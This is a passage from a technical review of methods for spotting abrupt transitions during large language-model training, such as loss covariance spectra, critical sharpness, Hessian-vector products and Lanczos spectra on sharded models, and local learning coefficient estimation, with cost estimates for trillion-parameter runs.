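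The method reportedly worked as an early signal in all four settings, with almost no tuning. That is impressive for a single statistic that takes little compute, since the settings have little in common. The deep linear and grokking results are especially interesting because the theory above gives reasons to expect first-order behaviour there.

These were small-scale tests, however, and the researchers already knew that a transition was there. They reproduced each transition, located it directly, and then checked where the spectral heat capacity spiked relative to it. Such tests can show that the signal accompanies transitions, but not how often it would appear during a million steps in which nothing of interest happened.

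The settings also differ from frontier pretraining. Of the four, only induction heads are known to form during the pretraining of ordinary language models, and they probably appear near the start of a frontier run. Emergent misalignment is the most relevant to safety, but it arises in later training on a specialised dataset.

Reported lead times in this field call for caution, as another proposed signal shows. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) follows a ratio, β/βc, derived from a theory of how concepts emerge. In one experiment, an image model trained normally for two passes through a small dataset, and then one copy was switched to very small batches. After 25 further batches, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.98 in the altered run and 6.48 in the healthy one, while the training losses, 6.869 and 6.809, differed by no more than the usual noise. The paper warns against quoting its lead times as detection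 times for real use, because they come from a single random starting point per condition and thresholds chosen after the fact. The early gap in the ratio also predicted an improvement in one measure of the model's quality, so a developer who took it for a sign of trouble would have been wrong.

### Gradual learning looks similar

One objection to the 2RDM is that it may track learning in general, not only transitions. If a model slowly gets better at arithmetic, its losses on arithmetic examples will fall together, and the 2RDM measures this kind of shared movement.

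In the three-example case, if the losses on A, B and C all fall smoothly from 2.3 to 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 over the four records, every covariance is 0.05 and the eigenvalues are 0.15, 0 and 0. The spectral heat capacity is 0.005, which is 25 times its value when the losses fluctuated together, and PR is again 1. Yet nothing abrupt has happened, and a developer could have predicted the later losses by extending a straight line.

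Subtracting each example's trend before computing the covariance would bring the statistic back to zero here. But a transition is also a fall in loss shared across examples, so a correction strong enough to remove all gradual learning would also remove part of the signal the monitor is meant to detect. A threshold might separate steep shared falls from shallow ones, but the choice of threshold would then determine what counts as a transition.

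How much this matters depends on the purpose. A safety team might be happy to learn that a group of related examples had started to improve together, whether suddenly or gradually, especially if the top eigenvector identified them. But it would be a problem for anyone who treated each spike as evidence of a stage boundary, because a frontier model is probably learning many things gradually at any given time, and the shared changes in loss from all of them would enter the same matrix.

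### Choosing the probe set

Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge the more basic limitation that a new ability will not show up in the matrix if no example in the probe set depends on it, because it then has no effect on the recorded losses. They point out that any interpretable method of detecting transitions has this problem. Chemists have a similar problem when they describe a molecule with a finite set of mathematical functions. If the set is badly chosen, the breaking of a bond may not show up in the calculation.

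In small experiments the data are simple, so a modest random sample usually covers what the model is learning. With web-scale text, a sample like that can miss rare abilities. Suppose an ability affects one passage in 10,000, and a developer picks 1,000 passages at random. There is about a 90% chance that the probe set contains no relevant passage. The statistic needs at least two such passages to detect their losses moving together, and the chance of getting two or more is below 0.5%. To expect 20 of them, the developer would need 200,000 passages, which starts to reduce the method's advantage of needing little compute.

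Developers could instead deliberately choose examples, such as passages about cyberattacks or deception. This would work for abilities that someone has already thought of. It would make the method more like capability evaluation, though it might give an earlier signal. But the right examples can be hard to choose. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, and a team training a model on bad medical advice, and worried only about medical advice, would have had little reason to add unrelated moral questions to its probe set.

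Developers could instead look for transitions in the weights, which requires no probe set and so no guess about what the model will learn. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) keeps a window of recent parameter updates and studies their singular values, much as Huang and colleagues do for weight changes. A change in the gap between neighbouring singular values signals a transition. This method doesn't identify the affected examples, and it needs a lot of storage. Ten updates of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 20 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, although differences between saved checkpoints might work instead.

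The published results cover only small models, and the informative ratio between singular values differed between them. In a model with 51 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose, levelled off and then collapsed. In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the ratio of the third to the fourth followed the loss on held-out text. The main event in GPT-2 coincided with a plateau in the loss, so a developer watching the ordinary loss curve would have had about as much notice.

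## Measuring the curvature of the loss on a sharded model

Losses on a probe set give only an indirect view of the loss landscape. Hennick and Corlouer expect those losses to move together before some transitions because the landscape flattens in one direction, so a developer might prefer to measure the landscape's curvature directly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes that curvature near the current parameters. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a trillion-parameter model's Hessian has 10²⁴ entries, too many to store. Researchers instead extract a few numbers from it, most often the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue and gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

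*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that most sharpness studies have used models of about 10 million parameters. The standard solvers can need hundreds of iterations, and each iteration uses operations that fast training code often does not support. Two methods from 2026 avoid those operations. Kalra and colleagues, at Meta, estimate a form of sharpness from forward passes alone and have applied their method to a model with 7 billion parameters. A different group uses ordinary gradient passes to sketch the whole range of eigenvalues and has tried this on a model with 120 billion parameters.

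### Finding the largest safe step

A one-dimensional valley with the same curvature λ everywhere has loss *L*(*x*) = λ*x*²/2. The gradient is λ*x*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves *x* to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If η = 0.1 and λ = 15, every step multiplies *x* by −0.5, and *x* converges to the minimum at 0. If λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. For gradient descent to converge, the learning rate must stay below 2/λ.

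Kalra and colleagues use this relation in reverse. They find the largest safe step by trial and derive a curvature from it. At each training step the optimiser produces an update direction Δθ for the parameters θ. The critical learning rate is the smallest step along that direction that makes the loss rise:

η*c* = inf{η > 0 : *L*(θ − ηΔθ) > *L*(θ)}.

The critical sharpness is then λ*c* = 2/η*c*.

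The search for η*c* starts from the previous estimate and doubles it until the loss rises, or halves it if the loss has already risen. This gives a lower and an upper bound. The search then tests the midpoint, replaces one of the bounds with it, and repeats until the bounds are within one sixteenth of each other. For example, if the true value is 5.3 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the previous estimate was 4, doubling gives bounds of 4 and 8, and testing the midpoint, 6, narrows them to 4 and 6.

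| Step tried | Loss | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falls | above 4 |
| 8 | rises | 4 to 8 |
| 6 | rises | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | falls | 5 to 6 |
| 5.5 | rises | 5 to 5.5 |
| 5.25 | falls | 5.25 to 5.5 |

The estimate is the midpoint of the last interval, 5.375, which gives a critical sharpness of about 3,700. The search took six forward passes, and Kalra and colleagues report that five or six are usually enough. The first measurement takes longer because there is no earlier estimate to start from.

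Six forward passes use as much compute as two gradient passes, so in the hypothetical run with seven-second steps, one measurement would take about 14 seconds on a full batch, or less on a smaller batch. Sharding adds little difficulty, because each chip can compute its own slice of the update from the optimiser's records, shift its slice of the weights, and run the usual forward pass.

Saved checkpoints are harder to measure if they contain only the parameters, because Δθ depends on the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. Kalra and colleagues had this problem with the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one of Ai2's open models. At each checkpoint they froze the weights, spent 100 steps rebuilding the averages, and then averaged the critical sharpness over 100 more. They used batches 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the level of the curve but probably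 not its trend. Measuring each checkpoint took only as much compute as six or seven of the original training steps. A developer who had saved the running averages would need much less.

### How it relates to the top eigenvalue

Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the direction in which the optimiser is about to move. If the loss is roughly quadratic near θ, it equals the directional sharpness, and for plain gradient descent this is a weighted average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues:

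λ*dir* = Σ *c*ᵢ²λᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ²,

where *c*ᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector *i*. It can never exceed the top eigenvalue, and it equals it only when the gradient points entirely along the top eigenvector.

Directional sharpness can be far below the largest curvature. Suppose the loss has two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1. If the squared length of the gradient is split equally between them, the directional sharpness is 50.5. If only 1% of it lies along the steep direction, the directional sharpness is 1.99, although the largest curvature is still 100.

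This can produce a misleading jump. Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier on its entire dataset at every step. The true sharpness rose progressively, but the critical sharpness stayed almost flat early on and then shot up. Their formula suggests that it did so because the gradient had turned towards the steep direction. Someone using the critical sharpness to find stage boundaries would have marked one there, even though the curvature had been changing gradually. With smaller batches, which are closer to how developers train language models, both measures rose gradually from the start.

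### The learning-rate schedule shapes the curve

When a network trains at a constant learning rate η, its sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then oscillate there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The loss keeps falling over longer periods, even though classical theory predicts that training will diverge at that point.

The sharpness a monitor measures therefore largely follows the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues showed this in a transformer with about 100 million parameters. The sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the limit while the rate held steady, and climbed as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, slightly below the limit.

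In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens on more specialised data. This was the first evidence of such sharpening at that scale, and it shows that the measurement works. But the learning rate, η, was falling throughout, on a cosine schedule that would have reached a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens. When pretraining stopped at 4 trillion, the rate was about 19% of its peak, so the limit of 2/η had risen more than fivefold. Sharpness would be expected to rise because of the schedule alone.

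An obvious correction is to plot the measured sharpness divided by the current limit. With AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the update of each parameter, the relevant Hessian is rescaled in the same way and the limit becomes

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and β₁ controls how long the optimiser remembers past gradients. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19. A model that stays at the edge of stability would give a nearly flat ratio, though, and a flat line is of little use for detecting anything except a departure from the edge.

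Researchers disagree about how much of pretraining takes place at the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested models of up to 787 million parameters. At saved checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation corrected for negative curvature, then simulated training on it at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so the model was close to the edge. Training near the edge was common in their runs, but not once the learning rate had become small enough or when batches were below a critical size.

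Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, reply that changing only the learning rate misses a second kind of edge. They also varied the batch size, in a 168-million-parameter model, and found that training with small batches sits at an edge set by noise, where cutting the batch size further can cause divergence. They conclude that most language-model training happens at one edge or the other. If they are right, sharpness reflects the training settings for most of a run, but if Cai and colleagues are right, it may vary more freely late in training, after the learning rate has decayed.

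The answer may also depend on the optimiser. The developers of Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, which rescales updates differently from Adam. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines training with Muon in models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters.

Developers may also want to install the tool because it can help set the data mix, and such a statistic is much easier to justify to a training team than one that only serves safety research. Kalra and colleagues define a relative version, which measures how far the model can move along the update from one dataset before its loss on another rises. They used it to choose how much ordinary pretraining text to mix into later training on mathematics so that the model would not forget what it knew. They estimated about 70% from the measurement, and in actual training runs about 60% gave the best balance between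 a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without gathering the weights

To learn more than one number about the Hessian, researchers multiply it by vectors. The Hessian-vector product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along *v*, and computing it doesn't require the full matrix.

The standard way to measure curvature is to differentiate the gradient computation a second time, but this fails under FSDP. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that FSDP combines gradients across chips without recording the operation for automatic differentiation, so the record is incomplete and can't be differentiated again. FlashAttention also usually has no second derivative implemented. Granziol's software switches FlashAttention off and assigns whole layers to different GPUs in one machine. This works, but only one GPU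 is busy at a time.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, replace the second derivative with a difference between two ordinary gradients:

*Hv* ≈ [∇*L*(θ + ε*v*) − ∇*L*(θ − ε*v*)] / 2ε.

The procedure under FSDP has four steps:

1. Each chip adds ε times its slice of *v* to its slice of the weights, and the system runs a normal gradient pass over a fixed set of data.
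2. Each chip subtracts 2ε*v*, which puts the weights on the other side of the starting point, and the system runs a second gradient pass over the same data.
3. Each chip adds ε*v* to restore the weights.
4. Each chip subtracts the second gradient from the first and divides by 2ε. It now holds its own slice of *Hv*.

No chip needs the full weights or the full vector. FSDP still gathers each layer temporarily during the two passes, as it does in any training step, but the slices it gathers already include the shift. The only new communication is an occasional single number, such as the length of a vector. The work is therefore two gradient passes plus some simple arithmetic on each chip.

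### Choosing the size of the shift

The shift ε must be small enough for the difference to approximate a derivative, and large enough for the two gradients to differ by more than the rounding error. For example, *L*(*x*) = *x*⁴ has gradient 4*x*³ and a true second derivative of 12 at *x* = 1.

| ε | Result with exact gradients | Result with gradients rounded to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.04 | 12.0 |
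| 0.001 | 12.00 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 12.00 | 0 |

With the smallest shift, both gradients round to 4.00 and the curvature disappears.

Granziol and Juarev show that the approximation error grows with ε² and the rounding error with 1/ε, so the best ε scales with the cube root of the arithmetic's precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, they estimate that the best ε is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and gives an error of about 10⁻⁵. In bf16, the 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 10⁻¹ and the error is about 10⁻².

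Their own experiment points to smaller shifts. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the largest eigenvalues stood out from the rest when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², they no longer stood out, and the result looked like a random matrix. A developer would therefore have to calibrate ε for each model, and a poor choice would produce a plausible but meaningless curve. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave consistent results across the 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ range.

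Another rounding problem gets worse as models grow. The vectors have length 1, so in a model with 120 billion parameters a typical entry is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the setting Granziol and Juarev used at that size, the typical weight shifts by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01, a plausible size for a weight, are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so most of those shifts would round away. In bf16, the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Smaller weights would still move, so the model would shift in a different direction from the intended one. The published error formula covers rounding in the gradients but not this effect. Developers could fix the problem with a larger ε or more precise weights, but a trillion-parameter run would need its own validation.

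For the same reason, adding a shift and then subtracting it may not restore the weights exactly, so measuring on a copy or a saved checkpoint would be safer than measuring on the live weights.

### From products to a picture of all the eigenvalues

The Lanczos algorithm turns a series of Hessian-vector products into estimates of the eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector *q*₁ of length 1. At each step *k* it

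1. computes *Hq*ₖ,
2. removes the parts that lie along *q*ₖ and *q*ₖ₋₁ and records their sizes, and
3. rescales what is left to length 1 and uses it as *q*ₖ₊₁.

After *m* steps, the recorded numbers fill a small *m* × *m* matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. A laptop can compute this matrix's eigenvalues, which approximate eigenvalues of the Hessian, with the extreme ones converging first. Each has a weight, roughly the fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues it represents. Together, the eigenvalues and weights give an estimate of the spectral density, the distribution of curvature over all directions.

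Granziol's ten-step run on a 70-billion-parameter model produced ten values. One was near zero and had a weight of almost exactly 1, so the loss was flat in nearly every direction. The other nine ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 and had tiny weights. The most negative value had a weight of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to one or two directions in a model of this size.

Rounding errors limit how many steps the algorithm can usefully run. The vectors *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on should all be at right angles to each other, but the errors gradually spoil this, and the algorithm then reports false copies, known as ghosts, of eigenvalues it has already found. Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps and recommends running fewer than 20 steps on large models. Storing every vector and correcting each new one against all the earlier ones fixes the problem.

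Meterez and colleagues did this for 1,200 steps on their much smaller model. Without the correction, their estimates lost accuracy after about 100 steps. They note that runs of 10 to 20 steps resolve the small eigenvalues poorly. As a rule of thumb, *m* steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/*m*² of the largest, which is 1% for 10 steps and about a millionth for 1,200.

### Timings, and the claim about a trillion parameters

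Granziol and Juarev timed their method mostly on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Model and method | GPUs | Sequences in batch | Time for one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, new method | 1 | 160 | 12.40 s |
| Qwen 0.6B, new method | 8 | 160 | 2.16 s |
| Qwen 32B, new method | 8 | 64 | 9.36 s |
| Qwen 32B, new method | 16 (two machines) | 72 | 5.20 s |
| Qwen 32B, new method, compared with HessFormer | 8 | 80 | 22.21 s |
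| Qwen 32B, HessFormer | 8 | 32 | 89.57 s |

Eight GPUs were 5.7 times as fast as one, and two machines were 1.8 times as fast as one. Lanczos added less than 2% to the time spent on matrix-vector products. The new method was about four times as fast as HessFormer, and its advantage may be larger because it was timed on a bigger batch. The new method's two single-machine times for the 32-billion-parameter model differ by more than batch size would explain, so the comparison with HessFormer probably used different settings.

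These are good results for a research prototype, and they support the claim that the method works under FSDP on up to 16 GPUs. Granziol and Juarev also say it enables analysis at trillion-parameter scale, which they have not tested. Analysis at that scale is plausible with FSDP, since each product has the same communication pattern as two gradient passes. But the factor of two comes from counting passes, and the timing tables do not compare a product with an ordinary training step.

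Their largest experiment estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. It used ten Lanczos steps, sequences of only 64 tokens and no correction for ghosts. They call the plot "only indicative", partly because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

The choice of data affects the results. When Granziol measured a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on its own training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample grew, but they remained when the text came from a different source. A developer would have its own model's training data, so its results should be easier to interpret than those of outside researchers. It might also need less data than expected, since Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between the spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens.

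### Measuring one layer at a time does not work

Many practical methods treat each layer separately, which is especially convenient when different chips hold different layers. These methods assume that the Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning that changing one layer's weights doesn't affect the gradients of the others.

Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption. They picked a random direction *v* and computed *Hv* twice for each layer, once with all of *v* and once with only that layer's part of it. In Qwen 0.6B, the relative error averaged 0.94, where guessing zero every time would give an error of 1. The cosine similarity between the two answers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.31. For a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model that they had trained further, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was 0.004.

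So most of a layer's curvature in a random direction comes from its interaction with other layers. The test does not show how well a layerwise method would find the single steepest direction, which may lie mostly within one layer. But measuring the whole spectrum has to involve the whole model.

### Other ways of splitting the model

Granziol and Juarev include tensor and pipeline parallelism in their scope but tested only FSDP. Because the method needs only gradients at shifted weights, it should carry over to any system that can train the model, though some of the details would take work.

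With tensor parallelism, each chip would shift its own piece of a matrix, but several chips often hold identical copies of small components, such as the weights that normalise activations. Those chips must all apply the same shift so that the copies stay identical. The system must also count the shared weights only once when it computes the length of a vector, or the eigenvalues would be wrong.

Pipeline parallelism suits Hessian-vector products fairly well, because each of the two gradient passes can stream many small batches through the layers. It suits critical sharpness less well, because each trial step in the search depends on the previous result and can't start until the pipeline empties. Developers could reduce the waiting by testing several step sizes at once, though this would take a few extra forward passes.

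Mixture-of-experts models raise a more serious difficulty. A small shift in the weights can change which experts the router picks for a token, which makes the loss jump. The error formula requires the loss to have four continuous derivatives, so it does not hold across a jump. If a token switches experts between θ − ε*v* and θ + ε*v*, the method divides the resulting jump in the gradient by the small number 2ε and gives a large curvature that may not exist. Averaging over many tokens would dilute this effect but might not remove it.

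The probe data matter too, because an expert that receives no tokens has no gradient and will look perfectly flat. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, so its spectrum, measured on 64-token sequences, may contain both errors.

Attention kernels such as FlashAttention cause the least trouble. Both new methods can use them unchanged, because neither needs a second derivative from the kernel.

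### How much curvature costs

Huang and colleagues consider curvature too compute-intensive for routine online checks, while Granziol and Juarev claim "only a modest constant-factor overhead over first-order training". They are judging different measurements. Huang and colleagues were designing monitors that run continuously inside the training loop, and they rule out repeating any part of the model's computation there. In the revised version of their paper, they describe even attention entropy and the largest attention score as compute-intensive to obtain or hard to connect to a particular fault. Granziol and Juarev compare one Hessian-vector product with one gradient pass, and a usable spectrum needs many products.

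The table gives rough figures for the hypothetical run, assuming a trillion parameters, a probe set the size of one 10-million-token batch, and the use of all the run's chips. Each stored vector takes as much space as the weights, or 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

| Measurement | Gradient passes | Time | Memory for stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness | 2 | 14 seconds | little or none |
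| One Hessian-vector product | 2 | 14 seconds | 2 TB |
| Lanczos, 10 steps, no correction | 20 | 2 minutes | about 6 TB |
| Lanczos, 100 steps, all vectors stored | 200 | 23 minutes | 200 TB |
| Lanczos, 1,200 steps, all vectors stored | 2,400 | 4 hours 40 minutes | 2,400 TB |

Granziol and Juarev's word "modest" is fair for the first three rows. Huang and colleagues' objection is fair for the last two, and even for the first if developers measure at every step, which would triple the run's compute.

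Memory becomes the tighter limit in deep runs. Storing 200 terabytes across 10,000 chips takes 20 gigabytes per chip, which might fit if the chips were not also training. A separate cluster of 1,000 chips with 100 gigabytes each could hold only half of it. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes and 16 GPUs to store 1,200 vectors for a model with 168 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 6,000 times as large. Granziol and Juarev suggest moving some vectors to ordinary memory or disk, which would free space on the chips but slow the corrections.

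The precision of the stored vectors also matters. Granziol and Juarev found bf16 precise enough for a stable spectrum, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored their vectors in fp16, a different 16-bit format, and used 32 bits instead. These findings may both be right, because the two formats have different weaknesses and the runs had very different depths. With 32-bit storage, the figures in the last column would double.

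Based on these numbers, a developer could feasibly measure critical sharpness or a ten-step spectrum at selected checkpoints, but computing a spectrum detailed enough to show the small eigenvalues would be a research project for each checkpoint.

### Does curvature mark stage boundaries?

The case for making even the less demanding measurement is weak so far. Kalra and colleagues did not compare their curves with stage boundaries. When OLMo-2 moved on to more specialised data, about 20% of it mathematics, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint. They report only a continuing rise in critical sharpness through this phase. Because the data had just changed, the jump is not a clean example of a model reorganising by itself, but a safety team would want a monitor to catch this kind of event.

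Granziol and Juarev measured finished models, so their results cannot reveal boundaries during training. Meterez and colleagues measured spectra at 10%, 50% and 100% of the training run and found that they barely changed over the second half, but three checkpoints are too few to rule out brief changes in between.

They also traced where in the network the large eigenvalues come from. With small and medium batches, the largest eigenvalues belonged mostly to the unembedding, the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for each token, and their number roughly matched the vocabulary size. With large batches, after allowing for Adam's rescaling, the most extreme eigenvalues sat almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that this comes from nearly dead neurons, which hardly ever activate and for which Adam takes disproportionately large steps.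 If the top of the spectrum mostly reflects the output layer and nearly dead neurons, something like an induction head could form and leave it almost unchanged.

Eigenvalues near zero also matter for early warning, because in the ball-and-valley picture the curvature in one direction falls towards zero as a second-order transition approaches. Sharpness measures only the steepest direction, and short Lanczos runs are least accurate near zero, where almost all the eigenvalues lie. The local learning coefficient is designed for the separate problem of measuring how much of the landscape is flat.

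A model that has been stuck on a plateau can escape along a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Cai and colleagues found such negative curvature throughout training in all their pretraining runs, so its presence cannot mark a particular moment, although changes in its size might.

In a more direct experiment, Meterez and colleagues replaced the model at a series of checkpoints with a linearised copy, which can adjust how it uses its existing internal features but cannot form new ones. They trained each copy on the same data and measured how long it predicted the real model's progress to within 10%. With large batches, a copy made 10% of the way through the run stayed accurate for only 0.3% of the run's tokens. Copies made at 50% stayed accurate for 2.3%, and copies made at 90% did so for the whole test period, which was 10% of the run. This suggests that the model was forming features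 rapidly early on and mostly refining them by the end. The experiment is decent evidence about when reorganisation matters for the average loss, at least in a model of this size, but a rare new ability could form late without affecting that average. The method is also a poor way to monitor training, because a developer would have to train a second copy of the model.

*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that the singular values of a model's weight matrices stabilize as the loss moves from its fast early descent to its slow later one. This links an internal statistic to a phase of training, but it does not involve curvature, and the phase change is already visible in the loss curve.

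A direct test would take little compute. Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model has well-documented stages, and its 3 million parameters are few enough for even a very deep Lanczos run. Researchers could measure critical sharpness and the full spectrum at closely spaced checkpoints, divide out the effect of the learning rate, and see whether either changes when the induction heads form. If neither did, developers would have little reason to attempt the same measurements on a trillion-parameter model.

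## Estimating model complexity by sampling around a checkpoint

Hoogland and colleagues have already run part of that test on the smaller of their two models, a 50,000-parameter transformer that does linear regression. They tracked the largest eigenvalues of its Hessian, and the sum of all the eigenvalues, through training. These statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries found with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The comparison favours the LLC because they used it to place the boundaries. But most of the stages also coincided with separately measured changes in the model's weights or behaviour, so the Hessian statistics did miss real changes.

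To estimate the LLC, researchers let copies of the model wander near a checkpoint and record how far the loss rises.

### Volume as a power of the tolerance

Suppose a checkpoint *w*₀ sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape. Choose a tolerance ε, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

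*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the LLC, and *c* is a constant. In some cases the exact law has an extra logarithmic factor. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure and a practical way to estimate it.

Two toy models with parameters *x* and *y* show what the exponent measures. One has a bowl-shaped loss, *x*² + *y*². The other has a valley-shaped loss, *x*², which stays the same as *y* varies from −1 to 1.

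| Tolerance ε | Area of the bowl within tolerance (πε) | Area of the valley within tolerance (4√ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.04 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.004 |

Each time the tolerance falls 100-fold, the bowl's area falls 100-fold and the valley's falls 10-fold. The LLC is therefore 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley. In simple cases like these, a parameter with an ordinary quadratic loss adds ½, a free parameter adds nothing, and a parameter whose loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼. A model with *d* parameters and no flat directions would have an LLC of *d*/2. Neural networks have far lower values because many changes to their parameters don't affect what they compute. A model with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that describing its parameters to within the tolerance takes fewer bits. Halving the tolerance takes about λ more bits, where λ is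 the LLC.

Curvature does not affect the exponent. A bowl with loss 25*x*² + *y*² is much steeper in one direction, but the area where the loss is below ε still shrinks in proportion to ε, so its LLC is 1. The losses *x*⁴ + *y*⁴ and *x*²*y*⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their LLCs are ½ and ¼.

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent parameter settings. The theory also gives a reason to expect development in stages. A Bayesian learner with *n* data points favours the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, which is approximately *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. If a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 100, the learner favours the simple solution until *n* reaches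 about 104,000, then switches abruptly to the complicated one.

Hoogland and colleagues treat the theory as an analogy, because training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. The theory describes switches in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. In their language model, though, the LLC fell during the third stage, while the previous-token heads were forming, and nobody has fully explained why.

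### The estimator and the sampler

Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the loss of randomly sampled neighbours:

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint).

The samples come from a distribution whose density is proportional to

exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2) |*w* − *w*₀|²).

Here *n* is the number of data points, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the sampler avoids parameters with high loss. The localisation strength γ controls how tightly the sampler stays near the checkpoint.

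If the loss along one direction rises as *hx*²/2 and γ is negligible, the samples have variance 1/(*n*β*h*) in that direction. This adds 1/(2*n*β) to their average excess loss, whatever the curvature *h*, and multiplying by *n*β gives ½. A free direction adds no excess loss. The formula therefore correctly gives 1 for the bowl, which has two curved directions, and ½ for the valley, which has one.

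To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with noise added:

1. Load the checkpoint *w*₀ and measure its loss.
2. Draw a small batch of text and compute the loss and its gradient at the current parameters *w*.
3. Move *w* by −(ε/2) × [*n*β × gradient + γ(*w* − *w*₀)], where ε is now the step size, and add random noise with variance ε to every parameter.
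4. Record the batch loss, which the gradient pass has already produced.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Researchers often discard the early ones, known as the burn-in, because the sampler has not yet spread out.
6. Run several such chains with different random noise, average all the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by *n*β.

### What one estimate takes

An estimate processes an amount of text equal to the number of chains times the number of steps per chain times the batch size, and each step needs one gradient pass over its batch. The largest model in the table below is from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which used the Pythia models.

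| Model | Chains × steps × batch | Sequences per checkpoint | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformer, 50,000 parameters (Hoogland and colleagues) | 10 × 5,000 × 1,024 | 51 million | up to 72 CPU-hours for a whole run |
| Two-layer language model, 3 million parameters (Hoogland and colleagues) | 20 × 200 × 100 | 400,000 | about 200 GPU-hours for all checkpoints |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters (Urdshals and colleagues) | 4 × 100 × 32 | 12,800 | about 3.5 GPU-hours for one checkpoint |

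The estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model used about 26 million tokens, roughly a sixteenth of the number used at each checkpoint of the tiny language model. Developers may be able to save more. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the language-model run with fewer chains, each run took only about two hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. In the regression model, batch size barely affected the estimates across the range they tried. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports a similar calculation, with 8 chains of 4,000 steps, that took about one TPU-hour per run.

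Sharding should cause little trouble in principle, because each sampling step is almost an ordinary training step. Each chip can add noise to its own slice of the weights and pull that slice back towards a stored copy of the checkpoint. The copy takes as much memory as the weights. Chains can run in parallel on different chips, but the steps within each chain have to run in order. Mixture-of-experts models cause the same difficulties here as they do for curvature.

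### Boundaries that the loss curve hides

Hoogland and colleagues' language model has two layers of attention heads but, unlike frontier models, no feed-forward layers. Its loss curve does not clearly show the boundaries between its stages. The regression model does have feed-forward layers, and two of its four boundaries are plainly visible in the loss. The language model is therefore better evidence that the LLC provides information the loss curve does not.

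To find the boundaries, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or came close to zero and then moved away. The boundaries depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve, whether they use the logarithm of the step, and how close to zero the slope must come. Once they fix these choices, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

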